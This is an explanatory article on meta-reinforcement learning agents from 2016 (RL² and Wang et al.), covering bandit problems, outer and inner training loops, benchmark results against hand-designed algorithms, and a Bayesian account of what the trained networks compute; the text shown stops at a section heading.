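# Meta-reinforcement learning agents as precursors of in-context learning

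## What is meta-reinforcement learning?

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent with reinforcement learning on many related tasks so that it can learn new tasks of the same kind quickly. In the memory-based version, the neural network's weights are fixed after training, and the agent learns a new task through changes in the network's internal state. Two groups, one at DeepMind and one at UC Berkeley and OpenAI, independently built such agents in 2016, four years before OpenAI's GPT-3 drew wide attention to similar behaviour in language models. The agents are an early example of training that produces a second learning procedure that nobody wrote by hand.

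### A machine with two arms

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning from reward. At each step an agent observes the *state* of its surroundings, picks an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that turns states into probabilities of actions. In the standard formulation, which Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, set out, interaction comes in episodes, and the aim is a policy π that maximizes the expected return

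J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An RL algorithm is then a function: the data from past episodes goes in and a policy comes out. In deep RL, a neural network with many layers represents the policy, or the estimates of future reward behind it.

The simplest RL task is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. In a two-armed version, the left arm pays a coin with probability 0.8 and the right arm with probability 0.3. The player has 100 pulls and does not know these probabilities. Each pull can earn a coin and also gives information about the arm. A player who settles on one arm too early may choose the worse one, but continuing to try both wastes pulls on the worse arm. This is the conflict between exploiting what one knows and exploring to learn more.

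Regret measures how well a player handles the conflict. It is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, write it as

R_T = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)),

where μ* is the expected reward of the best arm, μ(aₜ) that of the arm pulled at step t, and the sum runs over all T pulls. On this machine every pull of the right arm adds 0.5. Someone who pulls at random for 100 pulls can expect a regret of 25. Someone who tries each arm five times and then stays with the left one has a regret of 2.5.

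How much a player should explore depends on which machines the player expects to meet. If a factory builds only machines with one arm at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, then after a single win the odds are nine to one that the winning arm is the good one. If the factory instead sets each arm independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a single win raises the player's estimate for that arm from one half to two thirds, and the player learns nothing about the other arm. The *task distribution* is the set of possible machines, together with the probability of meeting each one. A player is *Bayes-optimal* if it gets the best possible average result over that distribution when all it knows about the current machine is what its pulls have shown so far.

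### Learning without changing the weights

A task is partially observable when the agent cannot see something that matters for its choice, such as the bandit's two payout probabilities. Beck and colleagues treat every unknown task as partially observable. The full state consists of the task's identity and the state within the task, but the agent sees only the latter, along with its last action and reward. A policy based only on the machine's current state cannot play the bandit well, because the machine looks the same before every pull. The policy has to depend on the history, or on a good summary of it, such as each arm's wins and losses.

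*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to the control theorist Feldbaum, who pointed out in 1960 that one could in principle compute the best policy for such a problem, though usually not in practice.

A recurrent neural network has the memory that the problem calls for. It reads its input one step at a time and hands some of its internal values on to the next step:

hₜ = f_θ(xₜ, hₜ₋₁).

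Here θ stands for the *weights*, the numbers that training sets, and hₜ for the *activations*, the values that change as the network processes its input. On the bandit, the input xₜ is the arm just pulled and whether it gave a reward. After four pulls of the left arm and three rewards, the activations can hold the equivalent of "left, three out of four". The weights determine how the next result changes that record and how the network uses the record to choose an arm. Even when the weights are frozen, the record changes with every pull, so the network's play can keep improving.

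Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences because the error signal tends to become very small or very large as it passes back through the steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), from 1997, counters this with memory cells that preserve their values by feeding them back to themselves. Learned gates control when new information enters a cell and when its stored value affects the rest of the network. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a later, simpler design for the same purpose. Wang and colleagues used LSTMs, and Duan and colleagues used GRUs.

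*In-context learning* means that a trained model gets better at a task by using material in its input, with no change to its weights. The bandit player with frozen weights fits that definition, although its input consists of pulls and coins. Most current language models are transformers, networks that keep internal values for each earlier piece of the input and use them at every step, rather than compressing the past into one running summary.

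### The outer loop and the inner loop

The network still needs weights that let it store useful information about past pulls and use it to choose the next one. Meta-RL learns these weights by training the network on many machines. The trainer draws a machine from the task distribution, clears the network's activations and lets it make 100 pulls, feeding each pull and its result back in as the next input. An ordinary RL algorithm then adjusts the weights in a way that should raise the total winnings. The trainer repeats these steps for thousands of machines.

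This slow process is the *outer loop*. The *inner loop* is the fast adaptation to one machine, which happens in the activations while the weights stay fixed. A *lifetime* is the stretch of interaction over which the network keeps its memory. (Wang and colleagues call it an episode, and Duan and colleagues call it a trial.) A lifetime can include several attempts at the same task, such as repeated runs through one maze, and the network keeps its memory from one attempt to the next.

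In symbols, the outer loop looks for weights θ that maximize

J(θ) = E over tasks M drawn from p(M) of [ Σₜ γᵗrₜ ],

with the sum running over the whole lifetime. The formula differs from the ordinary RL objective in two ways, and both matter. Because the average runs over tasks, the weights cannot simply store "pull left": on a fair mix of machines, left is the better arm only half the time. What they can usefully store is a procedure for finding out. And because the sum includes the early, ignorant pulls, a network that finds the good arm sooner scores higher. Nothing in the objective mentions learning, yet it rewards learning quickly.

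Meta-RL also has a branch in which the inner loop does change the weights. Its best-known method, MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), trains starting weights from which an agent can learn a new task in a few ordinary learning steps. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) treats MAML as the first landmark of this branch and RL² as the first landmark of the memory-based one. According to Beck and colleagues, the memory-based method is trained directly for Bayes-optimal behavior on its task distribution and can adapt after every step, but it has more trouble than the weight-changing methods with tasks from outside that distribution. They also point out that meta-learning of any kind needs far more training data than ordinary learning does, in exchange for faster learning afterwards.

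### The problem in 2016

That trade-off looked attractive in 2016 because deep RL performed well but learned very slowly. DeepMind's systems had mastered Atari games and beaten a Go champion. Many researchers expected general AI to be a deep RL agent that learned by acting in rich simulated worlds, and few expected it to come from text prediction.

The Atari results showed most clearly how much practice deep reinforcement learning needed. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), published in 2015, reached human level or better on 29 of 49 games. Duan and colleagues noted that it needed tens of thousands of episodes per game. That amounted to nearly 40 days of nonstop play, while the human player had about two hours of practice.

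*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) makes the fullest version of this complaint. It estimates that DQN had 924 hours of experience per game, almost 500 times as much as the human player, and looks closely at Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After 924 hours, DQN scored less than a tenth of the professional player's score. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96% of the human score, but one whose learning curve was available scored below 3.5% after two hours, close to random play. Two of the researchers tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play, and they matched or beat the professional's average within 15 to 20 minutes of practice. This was an informal test with two players, but the gap is so large that a better test would be unlikely to close it.

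Giving the agent a memory did not remove the problem. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) describes a recurrent version of DQN that still took 12,000 episodes to reliably get past Frostbite's first level. The agent trained on one game at a time, so it had no family of tasks from which to learn how to learn.

Lake and colleagues compared how people and DQN learn to play Frostbite. One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to the game after years of related problems, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and machines that are to learn as people do must also bring prior knowledge to new tasks. Duan and colleagues made the same diagnosis, the lack of a good prior, but proposed a different remedy. They hoped to get the prior from training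 on a distribution of tasks, whereas Lake and colleagues counted learning to learn as one ingredient among several, along with an early grasp of physics and of other minds.

### Learning to learn before 2016

Schmidhuber (2017) dates his first work on learning to learn to his 1987 diploma thesis. In the early 1990s he designed networks that could modify their own weights. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Learn by Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent*, call this perhaps the most general approach to learning to learn, but say its generality makes the learning rules very hard to train. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 1996, without a neural network, and Wang and colleagues credit them with what seems to be the first use of the term "meta-RL". In their 1998 book *Learning to Learn*, Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt gave a working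 definition, under which a system meta-learns if it improves at each new task faster, on average, than it did at earlier ones.

The 2016 agents descend directly from two 2001 papers by Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell. These papers built on a 1990 result by Cotter and Conwell, who showed that a network with fixed weights can learn. An ordinary learning rule computes a new weight from the old weight, the input and the error. Because this rule is a function, a recurrent network can approximate it. The "weight" that the rule updates can then circulate in the larger network as a signal, so no actual connection has to change.

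In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) added a way to find such networks automatically. They argued that any recurrent network is already a learning machine, though a hopelessly inefficient one when its weights are random. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, can make it a better one, as long as the training data comes from many different functions.

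In one experiment the functions were the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND and XOR. The network saw 256 examples from one function, then a run from another, with no signal to mark the change. At each step it received the two inputs and the correct answer to the *previous* step. This delay was essential because it made the network answer before seeing the correct answer, which it could then use only to improve later answers. After training, the network learned a new function in about ten steps. The experimenters found that its memory cells held a four-part binary code identifying the current function. A larger network learned quadratic functions of two variables from 30 to 35 examples. Six exact examples are in principle enough to determine the six coefficients of such a function, so the learned procedure was quick but far from optimal. Of the recurrent designs tested, only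 the LSTM succeeded fully.

Fifteen years later, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) scaled the scheme up to images in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*. They doubted that an LSTM's internal memory could hold enough about a new task, so they added an external memory that the network learned to write to and read from. The task was to name handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each episode used five characters with arbitrary labels, which changed between episodes so that the network could not store fixed character-label pairs in its weights. As before, the correct label arrived one step late. After 100,000 training episodes, they froze the network's weights and tested it on characters it had never seen. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by how often a character had appeared in the episode. Random guessing would score 20.

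| | 1st time | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 34.5 | 57.3 | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| LSTM | 24.4 | 49.5 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Network with external memory | 36.4 | 82.8 | 94.9 | 98.1 |

The network scored above chance on first sight of a character because, like the people, it tended to avoid labels that already belonged to another character. The people could neither take notes nor look back at earlier images, so the comparison was partly a test of short-term memory, which gave the network's table of slots an obvious advantage. The LSTM's scores are more relevant to later work, because they rose from near chance to above 60% with no external store and no weight changes.

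All of this was supervised learning. The network received the correct answer one step after each guess. A bandit player sees only the reward from the arm it pulls, not the reward the other arm would have given. Because the player's choices determine what data it learns from, a network that learns from reward must also learn how to explore. Duan and colleagues observe that supervised learning mostly does not pose this problem. The agents of 2016 kept the recurrent network and the frozen weights, but received their last action and its reward instead of the correct answer.

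## How did the 2016 agents learn to learn?

Duan et al. and Wang et al. published nearly the same method in November 2016. The groups differed more in what they wanted to find out. Duan's group mostly chose tasks with little structure, such as bandits with unrelated arms, for which good hand-designed algorithms already existed. Wang's group looked for tasks with regularities that a learned procedure could exploit and a general-purpose algorithm would miss.

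### One lifetime, step by step

The RL² agent trains in the cycle already described, in which the trainer draws a task, resets the activations, lets the agent play out a lifetime and, after many lifetimes, adjusts the weights. At each step the network receives the current state, the agent's last action, the reward for that action, and a flag that shows whether an episode has just ended. On the first step, placeholder values replace the last action and reward. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples its next action from those probabilities. A lifetime has a fixed number of episodes. When an episode ends, the task returns to a starting state, but the activations carry over into the next episode.

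The network in RL² was a GRU with 256 units. The outer loop used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an RL algorithm that limits how far a single update can shift the action probabilities. For the bandits, Duan and colleagues used batches of 250,000 steps and up to 1,000 updates, so a single agent could make up to 250 million pulls during training. They also tried wiping part of the memory at the start of every episode, but this did not improve the results.

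For their bandits, Wang and colleagues used a smaller network, an LSTM with 48 units. Its inputs were the last action, the last reward and the current step number. The outer loop was advantage actor-critic, in which the network outputs a policy and an estimate of how much reward is still to come. The algorithm makes an action more likely in the same situation if it leads to more reward than the estimate, and less likely if it leads to less. Training also included a bonus for varied choices, which gradually shrank to zero.

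The two designs treat memory slightly differently. Wang's group reset the activations at the start of every episode, and every episode brought a new task. RL² keeps the activations through several episodes of the same task. This matters a good deal in a maze but makes no difference on a bandit, because there is nothing to restart after a pull, and Duan's group counted each pull as an episode.

### Why the objective rewards exploration

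The outer loop maximizes the discounted sum of rewards over a whole lifetime. In RL², this sum continues across episodes, whereas in ordinary RL it would stop at the end of each one.

A small example shows what this does. Suppose that the left arm pays with probability 0.55 on every machine, while the right arm's probability varies from machine to machine, uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent with a single pull should choose left, since the right arm pays only 0.5 on average. An agent with two pulls earns 1.10 coins on average if it chooses left both times. It could also start with the right arm, stay there after a win and switch to the left after a loss. The first pull then earns 0.5. After a win, the chance that the right arm pays again is two thirds, so the second pull earns

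½ × ⅔ + ½ × 0.55 ≈ 0.608,

and the total is 1.108. The gain from trying the worse-looking arm is tiny here, but it grows with the lifetime. Over 100 pulls even this crude rule earns about 60.7 coins, against 55 for always choosing left.

The outer loop has to find such a rule by trial and error. TRPO and advantage actor-critic are both policy-gradient algorithms, which change the weights roughly in the direction

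Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ).

Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the network gave its action, based on its activations hₜ. The gradient ∇ points towards weights that would make that action more probable. Aₜ is the reward from step t onwards minus the reward the agent expected at that point. A losing pull that lets the agent find a better arm can therefore get credit for coins that arrive many steps later. Hoppmann and Scholz describe the resulting need to explore as implicit. On a bandit, maximizing total reward also minimizes regret, because the best arm's expected earnings do not depend on how the agent plays.

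A different objective would teach a different kind of exploration. Beck and colleagues give a general form that excludes rewards from the first K episodes of the agent's lifetime. RL² sets K to zero, so every mistake counts against the agent from its first step. With a larger K, an agent can learn to take larger risks in the early episodes. The version that adds up rewards across episodes is still in use. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies it to agents built on language models.

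In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested which ingredients exploration needs by removing them one at a time. They trained a small language model on three-armed bandits with no bonus for exploring, and scored it from 0 for random play to 1 for always pulling the best arm. The model scored 0.70 when each bandit lasted 30 episodes on average, 0.04 when every episode used a new bandit, and −0.05 when its memory was cut to the last 32 pieces of input. Repeated tasks and memory therefore seem essential for exploration.

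When they trained the model to maximize only the current episode's reward, it did about as well on bandits as before, although the example above suggests that it should have stopped exploring. They attribute this to useful noise in the model's reward estimates. Thompson sampling, a classic bandit method from 1933, draws a plausible payout for each arm at random and pulls the arm with the highest draw, and the noisy estimates may have had a similar effect. In a grid world where the agent had to find a goal, the same change cut the score from 0.67 to 0.41, so credit for later rewards seems to matter more when exploring takes several coordinated steps. However, this model learned from recordings of random play, which already contained plenty of exploration, whereas the 2016 agents learned from their own choices.

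### Bandits with something to learn about

Wang and colleagues started with a two-armed bandit whose arms were independent. Each arm gave a reward with its own probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a lifetime lasted 100 pulls. The agents trained for 20,000 lifetimes. The researchers then set the learning rate to zero and tested the agents on 300 new bandits.

The trained agents had lower regret than two hand-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound), but higher regret than a third, the Gittins index strategy. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average payout and shrinks the bonus as it pulls the arm more often. The Gittins strategy gives each arm a single number, its index, that reflects both its likely payout and the value of learning more about it, then pulls the arm with the highest index.

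Wang's group described the Gittins strategy as Bayes-optimal for a finite lifetime. According to Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, this is a mistake that others have made too. The strategy is optimal in general only when the game goes on forever and the weight given to rewards shrinks by a constant factor with each pull. For a fixed number of equally important pulls, it is a very good approximation and so a demanding standard, but a trained network could in principle beat it.

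The plotted curves also show the method at its best, because Wang and colleagues trained agents with 100 random settings of the learning rate and the discount and averaged only the top five. They picked those five on half of the test machines and plotted their results on the other half, so the scores are not just due to chance. But the curves cover only well-tuned agents, so they don't show how often an ordinary run would fail.

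In the simplest and most informative test, the experimenters removed the previous reward from the network's input and changed nothing else. The outer loop still used the rewards to adjust the weights, but performance dropped to chance on every bandit task, including the easiest. We would expect this if the learning happens in the activations. Without the reward in its input, the network can remember which arms it pulled but not what rewards they gave, and a fixed preference doesn't help because either arm is equally likely to be the better one. An ordinary RL agent doesn't need this input because it trains on one task with fixed rewards, which its weights can encode.

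The next bandits had two arms that depended on each other. If the left arm gave a reward with probability p, the right arm did so with probability 1 − p, so pulling either arm gave information about both. The probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9 in the easy version, 0.25 and 0.75 in the medium version, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the hard version. Another version drew p uniformly between 0 and 1. Thompson sampling and UCB treat the arms as unrelated, so they waste some of this information. An engineer could write an algorithm for linked arms, but would have to know about the link and work out how to use it.

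The trained agents learned the link between the arms from experience. On every linked version, agents trained on linked arms had lower regret than agents trained on independent arms, and they did about as well as the Gittins strategy. On independent arms, they did worse than the agents trained on independent arms. This could happen because an arm that pays 60% of the time must be the better one on a linked machine, so it makes sense to stay with it. An agent that does the same on an independent machine could miss an arm that pays 90% of the time.

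Training carried over unevenly between the linked versions. Agents trained on the easy and medium versions did well when p could take any value, and they matched or slightly beat agents trained on the hard version at that version. Agents trained on the hard version did relatively poorly on the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the hard version is difficult to learn. In that version, a single win shifts the odds that the chosen arm is the better one only from even to three to two, so the outer loop gets a weak signal about which choices were good.

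In all these tasks an agent could get by with always pulling the arm that looked best. The next experiment used a bandit where that strategy would not work. It had eleven arms with fixed payouts. One of the first ten was the target and paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and its payout identified the target. For example, 0.2 meant that the target was arm 2, and 0.3 meant arm 3. The target changed from lifetime to lifetime, and each lifetime lasted only five pulls.

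The informative arm pays the least on the first pull, an average of 0.55 against 1.4 for any other arm. But an agent that starts with it can then collect 5 on each of the four remaining pulls, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that ignores it and tries the other arms one by one until it finds the target can expect 11. The trained agents learned to pull the informative arm once and then go straight to the target. Thompson sampling, even with the correct odds for each arm, searched for the target one arm at a time. UCB tried every arm once, even after it had found the target.

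The last bandit changed while the agent played. In some lifetimes the good arm switched often and in others rarely, and only the rewards revealed which kind of lifetime it was. A simple model of learning from psychology, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, keeps an estimate V of an arm's value and updates it after each reward r by

V ← V + α(r − V).

The learning rate α sets how much the latest result counts. When payouts change quickly, old results become useless and α should be high. The trained agents had lower regret than this rule with its best fixed α of 0.5, and also lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB. Wang and colleagues then fitted the rule to the agents' choices and found that the α that fitted best was higher in the fast-changing lifetimes. The weights were the same in both cases, so the network must have adjusted its speed of learning in its activations. The fit improved further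 when they allowed for choices unrelated to the estimated values, which suggests that the network was not running exactly this rule. (The paper also has a two-step choice task and a version of Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys, which bear on the comparison with the brain.)

### RL² against hand-designed algorithms

Duan and colleagues used up to 50 independent arms and 500 pulls. To make the comparison with hand-designed methods fair, they gave Thompson sampling and the Gittins strategy the true task distribution, and tuned any adjustable settings for each problem. The table shows the average number of coins on 1,000 new machines.

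| Pulls | Arms | Random play | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

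Ten pulls are too few to tell the good methods apart. A greedy player, which always pulls the arm with the best average so far and never explores on purpose, also scores 6.6.

At 100 pulls and 10 arms, RL² scores slightly higher than Gittins, 83.5 against 82.8, but the lead is small enough to be noise. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017) reports 83.5 ± 0.8 on the same problem with a different network. RL²'s score is still striking for a network that started from random weights. The best of ten arms pays 0.909 coins per pull on average, so a player who knew the best arm from the start would earn about 90.9 coins, 7.4 more than RL².

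With 500 pulls and 50 arms, however, RL² earns 438.9 coins and Gittins 463.7. The difference is only about 5% of the total, but RL² has about twice the regret. A player who knew the best arm would earn about 490 coins, which is about 51 more than RL² and 26 more than Gittins.

Results on small random worlds followed the same pattern. Each world had ten states and five actions, with random rewards and random chances of moving between states, and each episode lasted ten steps. With ten episodes per world, RL² collected 156.2 in total reward, against 150.2 for the best of six hand-designed algorithms. It was still ahead of all six at 25 and 50 episodes, but trailed the best of them at 75. At 100 episodes it scored 1,913.7, behind four of the six, the best of which scored 1,973.9.

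Duan and colleagues attribute RL²'s early lead to the shortage of data. Ten episodes give an agent 100 steps of experience, far too few to learn how such a world works. (A simple count gives 50 unknown average rewards and 450 free transition probabilities, although the paper puts the number of unknowns at 140.) The rival algorithms are mostly designed to do well in the long run, so they keep exploring even when too little time remains to use what they find. RL² trained for exactly ten episodes and could learn to settle early for a decent strategy.

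### A fault in the outer loop

The weak results at long lifetimes had two possible causes. Either a GRU with 256 units could not hold and process the record of 500 pulls on 50 arms, or training had failed to find the right weights. To find out which, Duan and colleagues recorded games played by the Gittins strategy and trained the same kind of network, by supervised learning, to make the same choices. On new machines, this network scored as well as Gittins. So weights that produce this level of play exist, but the outer loop had not found them.

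Imitation is a much easier way to learn, since the network gets the right choice at every pull instead of only a noisy reward. The discount may have made learning even harder for RL². With γ = 0.99, the value used for the bandits, the reward from the last of 500 pulls has less than 1% of the weight of the first, so the outer loop does little to reinforce exploration that only improves late rewards.

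The later comparison with a different network mostly supports the diagnosis. Mishra and colleagues kept TRPO as the outer loop but replaced the recurrent network with one that can look back directly at individual earlier steps. With 500 pulls and 50 arms, this raised the score only from 438.9 to 442.6, still far below Gittins. With 1,000 pulls it helped more, raising the score from 847.4 to 889.8, compared with 944.1 for Gittins. So at that length the memory design was also part of the problem, as Duan and colleagues had suspected it would be for very long lifetimes.

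Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found a case in which the outer loop fails more completely. In their bandit, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other arms average zero across all machines, but on any given machine the best of them gives much more than 0.5, so with 100 pulls it is clearly worth looking for. Yet in four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull the safe arm every time, for a total reward of exactly 50. Over the five runs, RL² averaged 56.1, while Thompson sampling scored 123.3.

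The trouble starts early in training, when the network cannot yet use what it finds and does not reliably go back to a very good arm after hitting it. At that stage exploring only lowers the total reward, so the outer loop trains the network to stop. After that, the network never gets the experience it needs to learn to exploit a discovery, and longer training does not help. When Norman and Clune lowered the safe arm's reward to zero, so that exploring no longer meant giving up reward, RL² did well. To remedy the failure, they trained one policy to explore and another to exploit, and combined them only after training. This method earned 127.7 on the original problem.

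This seems to conflict with the eleven-armed bandit, where the agents did learn to give up reward for information. The difference is probably that later rewards made up for the sacrifice sooner in that task. Pulling the informative arm gave up 0.85 coins on average, and a single correct pull afterwards brought 4 extra, so even an agent that used the information poorly could come out ahead. The bonus for varied choices may also have kept those agents experimenting long enough to learn this. An objective that rewards exploration in principle does not guarantee that training will produce an agent that explores.

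### Mazes

Bandits and small random worlds have no images or long journeys. Wang and colleagues pointed to a navigation experiment by Piotr Mirowski and others at DeepMind, who had not thought of it as meta-learning. The maze stayed the same, but the goal moved to a new place in each lifetime. A trained agent with LSTM memory took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory, which received only the current image, did not get faster.

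Duan and colleagues set a harder problem in which the maze changed too. The agent saw small first-person images from a 3D game engine and had to find a red target. It received +1 for reaching the target, −0.04 for every step and −0.001 for hitting a wall. The maze and target stayed fixed for two episodes of up to 250 steps each, so the best plan was to search efficiently in the first episode and walk straight to the target in the second. Training used 1,000 random mazes on a 5-by-5 grid. The tests used 1,000 new mazes of that size and another 1,000 on a 9-by-9 grid.

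In the small mazes, the agent reached the target over 99% of the time. Successful paths took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In the large mazes, it succeeded about 97% of the time, and the average path shortened from 180.1 steps to 151.8. Mishra and colleagues measured about 189 steps per episode for random movement in the small mazes and 420 in the large ones. The agent therefore had most of its advantage over random movement in the first episode, before it knew anything about the particular maze, because it had learned how to move and search in the outer loop.

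Remembering the first episode helped the agent, but not always. Its path in the second episode was no longer than its path in the first in 91.7% of the small mazes and 71.4% of the large ones, where an agent with no memory would manage this about half of the time. Sometimes the agent found the target in the first episode, then searched in the second as if it had never found it. Duan and colleagues also tested the agent over five episodes, although it had trained with only two. It kept most of its improvement in the small mazes, but its paths in the large ones grew longer again, to 169.3 steps in the third episode.

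Performance also varied greatly between training runs with different initial weights, and all of these maze figures come from the best run. Duan and colleagues expected a better outer-loop algorithm to fix the forgetting, but in this task a better memory alone helped a lot. Mishra and colleagues kept TRPO in the outer loop, and their network needed 34.8 steps in the second episode in small mazes and 105.9 in large ones, the latter almost a third fewer than RL².

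## What algorithm does the trained network run?

The 2016 experiments judged trained networks by their scores, which don't show how a network makes its choices, because different procedures can earn the same score. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), a DeepMind group that included several of the people behind the 2016 agents, proposed a general answer in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. They argue that a fully trained network acts as if it had a probabilistic model of its tasks and revised that model using Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence.

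### Learning to predict

The argument is simplest for a network that only predicts. In a simple example, each machine has a single arm, and the factory draws its chance of paying out uniformly between 0 and 1. Before each pull, the network gives a probability for a win. Its penalty, called the *log loss*, is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The penalty is large when the network is confident and wrong.

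Suppose the network trains on 900,000 of these machines. About 450,000 of them pay on the first pull, and about 300,000 of those pay again on the second. So after one win, the best prediction for the probability of another is two thirds. Its average log loss is 0.637, compared with 0.693 for a prediction of one half and 0.685 for a prediction of 0.8. Bayes' rule also gives two thirds, although no training step applies it. Machines with higher payout probabilities are more likely to pay on the first pull, so they make up a larger share of the sequences that start with a win than of all sequences. Ortega and colleagues describe this as Bayes' rule having already filtered the training data, so the network only has to match the frequencies.

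The general version takes two lines. A task θ comes up with probability P(θ) and produces a sequence of observations τ with probability P(τ | θ). If the network gives that sequence probability π(τ), its expected log loss is

−Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) log π(τ) = −Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ),

where P(τ) is the probability of the sequence averaged over all tasks. The loss is smallest when π(τ) equals P(τ). A network that reaches this minimum predicts the next observation xₜ from the earlier ones, x₍<t₎, with probability

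P(xₜ | x₍<t₎) = Σ_θ P(θ | x₍<t₎) P(xₜ | θ, x₍<t₎).

This is the average of the predictions for each task, weighted by how probable the task is given the observations so far. In practice, training averages over sampled tasks instead of summing over all of them.

The network can predict this well by tracking only the numbers of wins and losses, because after w wins and l losses, the best prediction is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), whatever order they came in. The two counts are a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps everything relevant to the task. Twenty pulls can produce more than a million sequences of wins and losses, but only 21 pairs of counts. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a fully trained network's memory works as a state machine that moves from one such summary to the next with each observation. However, the argument only requires the activations to differ when two histories call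 for different predictions, and they may also differ when the histories call for the same one.

### Learning to choose

The link to Bayes is even more direct for an agent that acts, because the outer loop maximizes expected reward averaged over the task distribution, and a Bayes-optimal agent is by definition one that achieves this maximum. The definition doesn't specify what such an agent has to compute.

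A machine has two arms. The player knows that the first pays 60% of the time, but doesn't know the second's chance of paying, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The player's belief about the second arm is a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the possible chances, shaped by two parameters, α and β. It starts as Beta(1, 1), which is flat. Each win on that arm adds 1 to α, each loss adds 1 to β, and the estimated chance of a win is α/(α + β).

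| Results from the unknown arm | Belief | Estimated chance of a win |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 |
| One win | Beta(2, 1) | 2/3 |
| One loss | Beta(1, 2) | 1/3 |
| Two wins | Beta(3, 1) | 3/4 |
| One win and one loss, in either order | Beta(2, 2) | 1/2 |
| Three wins | Beta(4, 1) | 4/5 |

Let Vₙ(α, β) be the most coins the player can expect from n remaining pulls, and let m be the estimated chance α/(α + β). Then V₀ = 0 and

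Vₙ(α, β) = max{ 0.6n, m[1 + Vₙ₋₁(α + 1, β)] + (1 − m)Vₙ₋₁(α, β + 1) }.

The first option is to take the known arm for all remaining pulls. Once that arm is the better choice, it remains so, because pulling it gives no new information and leaves less time to use what the other arm might reveal. The second option is to try the unknown arm and then play optimally with the updated belief.

With three pulls left, the known arm is worth 1.800 coins. If the player tries the unknown arm and loses, the best plan is to take the known arm twice, for 1.2. If the player wins, it is better to pull the unknown arm again. Another win makes it the better arm for the last pull too, and a loss sends the player back to the known arm:

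V₂(2, 1) = ⅔(1 + ¾) + ⅓(0.6) ≈ 1.367.

Trying the unknown arm first is therefore worth ½(1 + 1.367) + ½(1.2) ≈ 1.783, slightly less than staying with the known arm. With four pulls left, the same calculation gives V₃(2, 1) ≈ 2.067 after a win and 1.8 after a loss. Trying the unknown arm is now worth ½(1 + 2.067) + ½(1.8) ≈ 2.433, against 2.400 for staying, so one extra pull is enough to make the information worth gathering.

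The Gittins index comes from the same comparison. An arm's index is the payout at which a known arm would be equally attractive. In this example, the unknown arm's index is about 0.591 with three pulls left and 0.616 with four.

The calculation uses only the unknown arm's wins and losses and the number of pulls left. A computer could work through the recursion before every pull, but a trained network can instead store in its weights a direct rule from these numbers to the best arm. This moves the work of the calculation into training, which Ortega and colleagues call amortization. Whether such a network is itself optimizing anything is a separate question.

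A different training signal would produce a different algorithm. Suppose the network learns, under log loss, to predict the choices of an expert who knows each machine's hidden payout and always pulls the better arm. The unknown arm is better on 40% of machines, so before seeing any evidence the network would choose it 40% of the time. This strategy, called Thompson sampling, chooses the unknown arm just as often with one pull left, when exploring is useless, as with a hundred. Ortega and colleagues show that a Bayes-optimal agent has to learn from reward instead. This is harder because the agent must improve its policy while it learns what the observations mean, and the Bayesian argument applies only if both succeed. In Norman and Clune's bandit with a safe arm, the agent stopped exploring during training before it could learn to use exploration.

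### Comparing the network with the optimal agent

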